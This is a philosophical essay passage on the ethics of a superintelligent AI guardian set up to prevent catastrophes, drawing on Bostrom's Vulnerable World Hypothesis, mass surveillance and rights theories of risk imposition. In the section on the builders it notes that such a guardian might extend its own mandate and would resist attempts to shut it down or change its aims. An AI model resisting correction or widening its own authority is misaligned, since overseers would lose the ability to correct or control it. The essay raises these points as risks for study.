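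Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what effective prevention might involve. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI systems interpret the recordings and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of the world's income. A cruder policy he mentions is to lock people up whenever unreliable evidence suggests more than a 1% chance that they will attempt to destroy a city. He thinks that after losing a few cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each real plotter.

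This ratio depends on how well the authorities can tell plotters from innocent people. Suppose there are 8,000 plotters and the authorities identify them all, but also wrongly flag one innocent person in 10,000. They would lock up about 800,000 innocent people, or a hundred for every plotter. If closer surveillance reduced the error to one in a million, they would lock up about 8,000, or one for every plotter. A guardian that respected privacy would therefore have to restrain more innocent people or let more plotters go ahead.

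Watching people might not count as force. Making a man wear a tag clearly crosses his boundary, but a guardian could learn a great deal about him from satellites, his purchases and the light that leaves his windows. It is unclear whether any of this enters an area his rights protect, so a theory based only on boundaries may not object to surveillance that most people would hate. The night-watchman proposal calls for "minimally intrusive surveillance" and speculates that even bioterrorism would not be very hard to detect.

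Bostrom acknowledges that the paper says little about the difficulties of mass surveillance and almost nothing about its dangers, partly because he considers them well known. He mentions that it could protect dictators from rebellion, let an intolerant majority control how everyone lives, and make people bland because they would assume everything they said was recorded. A world government that fell into the wrong hands might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He gives no overall verdict, and told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) puts more emphasis on the danger, warning that intense surveillance and restricting AI to a trusted few could lead to a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove.

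A guardian might avoid some of these dangers because no human officers would see the recordings. One reader of the night-watchman proposal suggested that an AI might be able to keep watch without using what it saw for anything else. But people would have to trust that the AI worked this way, and they would have very little power over it if they were wrong.

Bostrom also considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because a new threat might leave far too little time to build one. If a blogger explained how anyone could turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon, there might be only hours or days to respond. Bostrom admits that even an unused system could make oppression more likely.

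The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but considers it an open question. His *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the idea that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if governments remain as limited as they are now. He wants a response that keeps most of the benefits of a liberal society, and proposes looking for a form of "provably beneficial surveillance".

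Nielsen also points out that whether a cheap way to cause disaster exists depends on more than the laws of physics. Whether a germ can start a pandemic, for example, depends on how well people's immune systems respond to it. This suggests that instead of watching everyone, a guardian could invent better vaccines and air filters and offer them to whoever wanted them. That would violate nobody's rights, and each successful defence would leave fewer dangers to look for. Bostrom similarly favours developing protective technologies before destructive ones, but warns that this won't be enough if attack keeps its advantage over defence even after both are fully developed.

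### How narrow can the duty stay?

Thomson considers a case in which a man greets his neighbour on a hot day with "Hot enough for you?" and the neighbour flies into a rage and shoots the postman in the foot. She thinks the man who made the remark also caused the injury and infringed the postman's right not to be harmed, though he is not to blame. This matters little to human police, because nobody can predict which remarks will end in a shooting. A superintelligent guardian might foresee many such chains of events every day.

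On the factual view, the guardian would then have grounds to interrupt innocent conversations all over the world. It would stop far fewer acts than under a ban on every risk, since most remarks harm nobody, but those acts could come from any part of life. People could not know in advance what they were free to do. The further-decision principle avoids this by letting the guardian ignore the remark and stop the man who reaches for his gun. A superintelligence needs this principle more than a police force does, because it can trace many more harms back to innocent acts.

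Other duties could widen the guardian's mandate even if it left conversations alone. The night watchman would also prevent countries from claiming large parts of space too early and from making bad political systems permanent. If Singapore sent out probes to settle its share of the galaxy, the night watchman would stop them, even though the probes would attack nobody. Such decisions might be difficult to avoid, as one reader of the proposal noticed, because countries bargain based on what they expect to happen if talks fail, and the last resort has always been war. If a guardian takes away that option, something has to replace it. On Earth it could enforce existing property rights, but nobody owns the stars yet, so it would need a rule about who may claim them.

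Bostrom says his argument about policing supports only the ability to suppress activities that a very large majority strongly disapproves of. A guardian with this limit would see nearly everything but act on very little. It is possible in principle, and plainly better than a machine that managed people's lives. But its power would cover terrorists much more clearly than well-meaning scientists, since large majorities don't strongly disapprove of virology or of training AI systems. Bostrom would leave some of these cases to global governance, which he thinks should be able to regulate the development of potentially devastating technologies. If a guardian had that power too, it would again have to decide which research was too dangerous, and almost any field might someday qualify.

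People would still depend on the guardian even if there were limits on what it does. Someone it watches constantly is free only as long as it keeps to its rules, and can't build anything strong enough to resist it.

### The builders

Whoever creates a guardian exposes everyone to its possible errors. It might misjudge a risk, extend its own mandate or have aims its builders never intended. If it is strong enough to do its job, people may be unable to correct it, especially since the night watchman would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims outside the agreed procedures.

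Under the night-watchman proposal, the major powers would agree on the system's duties and verify that it was built to carry them out. That would be much better than a secret project, but not everyone at risk would have consented. In an argument about space, the author imagines a treaty of 1700 that gave England the whole galaxy outside the Earth in exchange for Canada. Such a treaty would have no authority today, partly because the powers of 1700 couldn't speak for people now alive and partly because they didn't understand what they were giving away. Both objections also apply to a treaty that creates a guardian, though a procedure for retiring the guardian would weaken them.

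Suppose the guardian has a 1% chance of killing everyone. If it forbids any act with a risk above one in a million, it would have had to forbid its own creation. Testing could hardly bring the risk below that threshold. To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, engineers would need about 3 million trials without a failure, and they can't test a world-governing system even once without exposing everyone to the risk.

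Some tests would let the builders proceed. Under Rothbard's rule, they commit no overt act of invasion by working on their own computers, but neither does a rival developer or a virologist. The test in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* might permit a guardian if its builders had taken such care that a disaster would need a special explanation. At present it probably wouldn't, because many experts expect advanced AI systems to go wrong for ordinary reasons. Both tests would apply equally to the builders' competitors.

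The most promising defence is that the guardian makes each person safer. If everyone faces a 5% chance of dying in a man-made catastrophe without it and a 1% chance with it, the builders impose a new risk but remove a larger one from the same people. This test needn't permit everything the guardian forbids. Once the guardian exists, most of the original danger is gone, so a rival that adds half a percentage point of risk may not bring a comparable benefit. It would therefore matter morally which system people built first.

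But a guardian that accepted its builders' defence would have to accept it from others too. It would have to allow a virology programme that reduced everyone's risk on balance, even if an accident could kill millions, and it would have to let a clearly safer successor replace it. A guardian with a strict rule against imposing risks would do neither, but its builders could not have built it without breaking that rule.

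The defence also depends on the two estimates. A sceptic who puts the danger without a guardian at 0.1% will think the builders are raising his risk tenfold. The builders can't appeal to the guardian's better forecast, because the guardian doesn't exist yet. People have the same reasons to doubt them as to doubt the AI developer who believes his own system will save the world.

McCarthy thinks that a person who is about to infringe somebody's right for a good enough reason should normally seek consent first, even if he doesn't have to obtain it. The person may skip asking when it would be too burdensome, as it would be for a driver who slightly endangers thousands of strangers. A worldwide consultation would be slow and expensive, but it is hardly too much to ask of people who propose to install a permanent guardian over everyone. They would still lack the consent of those who refused.

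Nozick's theory also gives the guardian's builders no special standing. He holds that a state has only the rights that each person already has, and that its agents are as liable as anyone else for violating rights. He also thinks a company should have unlimited liability to people who never chose to deal with it, and expects companies to carry insurance, though no insurer could cover human extinction. Most importantly, if a guardian may destroy a developer's computers because they carry a 1% chance of killing everyone, then on the day before the guardian was switched on, anyone could have claimed the same right against its builders.
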